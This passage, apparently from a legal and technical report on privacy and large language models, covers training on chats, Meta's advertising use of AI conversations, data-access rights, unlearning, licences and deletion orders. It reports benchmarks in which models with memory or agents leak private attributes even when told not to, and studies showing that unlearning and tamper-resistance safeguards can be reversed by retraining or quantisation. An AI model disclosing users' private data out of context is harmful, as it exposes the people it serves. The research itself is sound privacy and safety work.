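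*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford-led study, compared the privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It also covered related documents, such as subpolicies and help pages, and used California's privacy law as a framework. All six companies appeared to train on users' chats by default, and some kept chats indefinitely. The training data could include uploaded files and sensitive details such as health information. Four of the companies appeared to train on children's chats. The policies often left out essential information.

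The researchers studied only documents, so they could not establish what any company did with the data. Their findings apply mainly to consumer services, since business contracts often exclude training. But the study does show how little a careful reader can check. Six policies left specialists unsure whether children's conversations become training data, so an ordinary user is unlikely to find out.

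In Europe, Meta uses people's conversations with its AI features for training unless they object, according to its objection form, which Pesch examined in September 2025. It does not use private messages between friends and family unless someone in the chat shares them with the AI. One member of a group can therefore give Meta what another member wrote, for instance by asking the assistant to summarise a discussion of a friend's depression. An objection doesn't cover what other people post publicly about the person who objects.

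Using conversations for advertising is a clearer change of purpose than using them for training. In October 2025 Meta announced that from 16 December it would use conversations with its AI to choose which posts and advertisements to show. Someone who asked about hiking might see advertisements for boots. The change did not apply in the EU, the United Kingdom or South Korea when it took effect. Under the Court of Justice's reasoning in *Meta Platforms*, it is doubtful that Meta could rely on legitimate interests to introduce it in the EU without consent. Meta excluded topics such as health, religion and politics from advertising, but these are hard to separate from ordinary topics. A question about sleeping badly could be treated as interest in a mattress or as a sign of depression, and users cannot see how Meta has classified it.

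The right of access allows a more direct check. JURIST's *Austria supreme court rules Meta’s personalized ads unlawful* (2025) reports that Austria's Supreme Court ordered Meta to give Max Schrems a full copy of the personal data it held about him, including the sources, purposes and specific recipients. The court held that Meta's download tool was not enough and rejected its trade secrecy defence as unsubstantiated. A chatbot user could use the same right to ask whether a conversation had gone into a training set or an advertising profile. The answer would still come from the company, and it would not show how the conversation had changed a model's parameters.

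### Tests of assistants with memory

Information can also leave its original context even when a company keeps every promise it made about training and advertising. Many assistants remember earlier conversations, and some can read a user's email and calendar. An assistant that learned about a person's depression while helping with a letter to a doctor might later mention it in a letter to a landlord. Researchers can test for this without the company's cooperation because the mistake appears in the output.

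Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025), in *CIMemories*, gave language models the stored memories of invented people, each with more than 100 personal attributes, and set tasks for which some attributes were necessary and others inappropriate. The worst model revealed up to 69% of the attributes it should have withheld. OpenAI's GPT-5 wrongly revealed only 0.1% on a single task, but the share it had wrongly revealed at least once rose to 9.6% after 40 tasks, and to 25.1% when the researchers ran each prompt five times.

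The increase has a simple explanation. Suppose an assistant has a 0.25% chance of wrongly revealing a given fact in each task, and the tasks are independent. The chance that it reveals the fact at least once in 40 tasks is

$$1 - (1 - 0.0025)^{40} \approx 0.095$$

or about 9.5%. A low rate per answer is therefore little comfort to someone who uses an assistant every day. Telling the models to protect privacy did not solve the problem, because they tended to share everything or nothing. Models with fewer violations were often also less useful, since they left out facts the task required.

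Other tests had similar results. *MAGPIE* (Juneja et al., 2025) had AI agents work together on tasks in which each held private information. Even when explicitly told not to reveal it, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro leaked up to 50.7% of the sensitive information and GPT-5 up to 35.1%. In *PrivacyBench* (2025), assistants that searched a user's documents revealed secrets in up to 26.56% of conversations. A privacy instruction reduced this to 5.12%, but the search step still retrieved the secrets, so protection depended on the model withholding them.

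These percentages measure different things, so they cannot be used to rank the models across tests. They also describe models from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. Still, a regulator could repeat the tests on a product before and after each update, a check that a privacy policy does not offer. The tests cannot detect a company's own use of its conversation records, because that use does not show in the assistant's answers.

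### Removing data from a trained model

If an inspector establishes that a hospital trained a model on a patient's recording for an incompatible purpose, one possible remedy is machine unlearning, an attempt to remove the recording's influence without retraining the whole model.

*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2021) proposes preparing for deletion in advance by dividing the training data into groups, training a separate model on each, and combining the models' answers. If a hospital splits 1,000 patients into ten equal groups and one patient withdraws, it has to retrain only the model for that patient's group. In the paper's tests, this was 4.63 times faster than full retraining on shopping records and 2.45 times faster on pictures of house numbers. The removal is exact, but each model learns from less data and may be less accurate. The method does not help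 a developer that has already trained one large model on all its data.

Such a developer has to adjust the finished model, for example by running training in reverse on the unwanted example. The small depression formula shows why this is not true removal. The first patient, with $x_1 = 1.2$ and $x_2 = -0.8$, originally raised $w_1$ by 0.06. The finished formula gives that patient a probability of

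$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(0.9 \times 1.2 + 0.7 \times 0.8 - 0.4)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-1.24}} \approx 0.78$$

The error is now 0.22, so one reverse step lowers $w_1$ by about 0.03. Subtracting the original 0.06 would not be right either, because later adjustments depended on that change. If the hospital repeats the reverse step many times, the model becomes unusually inaccurate for this patient, which could reveal that the patient was once in the data.

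Evaluations of larger models have found the same kinds of failure. In *MUSE*, Shi, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested eight methods of removing books and news articles from language models. Most methods stopped the models from repeating the texts, but only one avoided severe leaks about whether a text had been in the training data. The methods also tended to damage the models' general abilities.

Tests show that unlearning in many cases hides information in a model without removing it, so it can be recovered. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that some unlearned models retained 21% of the knowledge they were meant to lose. When the researchers stored the parameters with less numerical precision, a common way to save memory, the figure rose to 83%. Deeb and Roger (2024) retrained models on some of the supposedly forgotten facts, and the models recovered 88% of their original accuracy on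 the others.

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) used the answers of a model that had undergone unlearning to train a partly scrambled copy of it. On artificial language and arithmetic tasks, the copy resisted relearning the unwanted material about as well as a model trained from scratch without it, and needed 60% to 80% as much computation. That is still a lot of computation for one patient's request.

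Even perfect unlearning would not limit a model to one purpose. Removing one patient's data would barely affect the depression detector, so an employer could still use it. Removing the model's ability to detect depression would prevent this, but would also make the model useless to the clinic.

### Training a model to resist new tasks

A developer can instead try to make a model hard to adapt to forbidden tasks. In *Self-Destructing Models*, Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) repeatedly simulated someone retraining a model for a forbidden task, then adjusted its starting parameters to make that retraining less effective. They also trained the model to stay good at its permitted task. In a small experiment, their language model could still identify people's professions from short biographies, but was much harder to adapt to identifying their gender.

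Later methods apply this idea to larger models and dangerous knowledge, with mixed results. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) re-examined two prominent defences and found that small changes to the attack, sometimes just reordering the retraining examples, could defeat them. A defence trained against simulated attackers may fail against an attacker its designers did not simulate.

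Leaving the knowledge out from the beginning works better. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters to remove text useful for making biological weapons. The filtering caused no noticeable loss of other abilities, and the models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on such text. They could still use the information if someone supplied it in a prompt.

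All these methods work only if the permitted task differs from the forbidden one, as predicting a profession differs from predicting gender, or ordinary biology from weapons. Like the censoring that Song and Shmatikov tested, they also require the developer to know in advance what to block. They can't allow a clinic to estimate depression from speech while stopping an employer from doing the same, because the task is identical and the recording doesn't show who is asking or how the result will be used. A hospital that keeps the model on its own computers can at least check who is asking.

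### Purpose labels and licences

A model could be distributed with a label that states what it is for. Responsible AI licences do this by letting people use a model only if they avoid listed uses, such as some forms of surveillance or discrimination. According to McDuff and colleagues (2024), about 40,000 software and model repositories had adopted such licences by the end of 2023.

Adoption does not show that users obey the conditions, and labels easily get lost. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2023) traced more than 1,800 text datasets back to their sources and found that popular hosting sites omitted the licence for about 70% of datasets and often stated the wrong one for the rest. Most of these licences concerned copyright, but a purpose label would have to pass through the same sites. If a model were trained on ten datasets, all ten labels would have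 to be correct before anyone could work out which uses they all allowed.

The ICO says that a developer who cites licences or terms of use as a safeguard must show that they contain effective data protection requirements and that users meet those requirements. This is hard to show when anyone can download the model anonymously. It is easier for a hospital that supplies a model to five named clinics, can inspect their records and can end the contract.

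### Fines, damages and deletion orders

A breach of purpose limitation can bring a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Authorities have occasionally used the rule against AI companies. In 2022 Italy's authority fined Clearview AI €20 million and ordered it to delete data about people in Italy. Clearview, an American company, had collected faces from the internet for a search engine it sold to police. One of the grounds was purpose limitation, because people had not put their photographs online for that use. Fines do little to deter a company with no offices or assets in Europe. France's authority fined Clearview the same amount that year, and added €5.2 million in 2023 because Clearview had not shown that it had complied.

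Authorities can enforce the law more easily against Meta. In November 2026 the Italian authority fined it €805 million over a Facebook feature. According to Sky TG24's *Garante* (2026), the feature had since 2023 suggested photos and videos from people's phones for them to post. Meta had reportedly not obtained specific consent. imgpress' *Facebook* (2026) reports that the order gives Meta 60 days to turn the feature off by default and ask for consent separately. The reports do not present this as a purpose limitation case, but requiring specific consent has a similar effect, because people must agree to this use of their photographs and not just to using Facebook.

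People can also claim damages. The Munich appeal court held in *Ansprüche bei Verarbeitung personenbezogener Daten durch Plattformen und Drittanbieter-Tools nach DSGVO* (OLG München, 2025) that processing data through third-party tools without sufficient purpose limitation and consent gives a right to compensation. It considered that €250 could be appropriate for the loss of control. Few people would sue for that sum alone, but 100,000 successful claims would cost a company €25 million. The court also recognised a right to have unlawfully processed data erased, but not to have them anonymised, according to the editorial headnotes on Gesetze Bayern (2025).

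The best-known orders to delete models come from the United States. Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, used its customers' photos to develop face recognition technology that it offered to businesses. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, alleged that Everalbum had misled customers about face recognition and had kept photos after promising to delete them. A 2021 settlement required the company to delete the photos of people who had closed their accounts, and the models and algorithms it had developed from users' photos.

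The FTC obtained similar terms in 2022 from the company behind Kurbo, a weight-loss app that had collected children's data without their parents' permission. In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid had to delete face recognition models after its system wrongly identified customers as shoplifters. Outside the United States, South Korea's privacy authority ordered Alipay in January 2025 to destroy a scoring model built on data that Kakao Pay had passed to it without users' consent.

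A deletion order can deprive a company of what it gained from the misuse, which a fine may not do. If a model earns €50 million and the fine is €5 million, breaking the rule is still profitable. But the American cases are a limited precedent for purpose limitation. The FTC acted against deceptive or unfair conduct and breaches of children's privacy law, so a company that had openly announced a broad purpose might have avoided some of these charges. The companies also settled, so no court tested how far the remedy extends. The models had narrow tasks and were cheap to replace. An authority that ordered the deletion of a general-purpose model because of a small part of its training data would find it much harder to show that the order was proportionate.

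German copyright cases suggest that courts may not accept technical difficulty as an excuse. In a case brought by GEMA, which collects royalties for musicians, a Munich court recognised that OpenAI could not easily remove song lyrics from a model. According to Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*, the court still held OpenAI responsible for preventing further infringements, which might require filters or retraining. Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany* reports a July 2026 ruling that works memorised in a model on German servers are infringing copies. A patient whose recording a model had memorised could make a comparable argument. That argument would not help patients whose recordings had contributed only to a general pattern, because no copy of them remains.

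### After the weights are published

Each of these measures loses force once the developer has published the model's weights, although not to the same extent.

| Measure | While the developer keeps the weights | After publication |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning | The developer can replace the model for every user | Old copies still contain the data, and anyone can try to recover what a new version hides |
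| Resistance to new tasks | The developer can also block suspicious requests | Anyone can try repeatedly to defeat it in private |
| Label or licence | The developer can close a user's account | The developer can sue users it identifies, but cannot stop others from removing the label |
| Fine or damages | The threat can change how the company uses the model | The company may still pay, but other people's copies keep working |
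| Deletion order | The company can delete every copy it controls | The order does not by itself bind strangers who hold copies |

The law still matters after a model has been published. An authority can ask large hosting sites to remove the model, which would stop many ordinary users from using it, but probably not a small recruitment firm that has already saved the file and tells nobody which model it runs.

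Publication also affects the right to object on which the Cologne judges relied. Meta told them that if a user objected later, it would leave that user's data out of future training, so the information would gradually fade from its AI. That may happen in new versions, but Meta also states in its form that many of its models are available through an open platform. A person who objects after a model's release can keep their posts out of the next one, but the objection does not change copies already on other people's computers.
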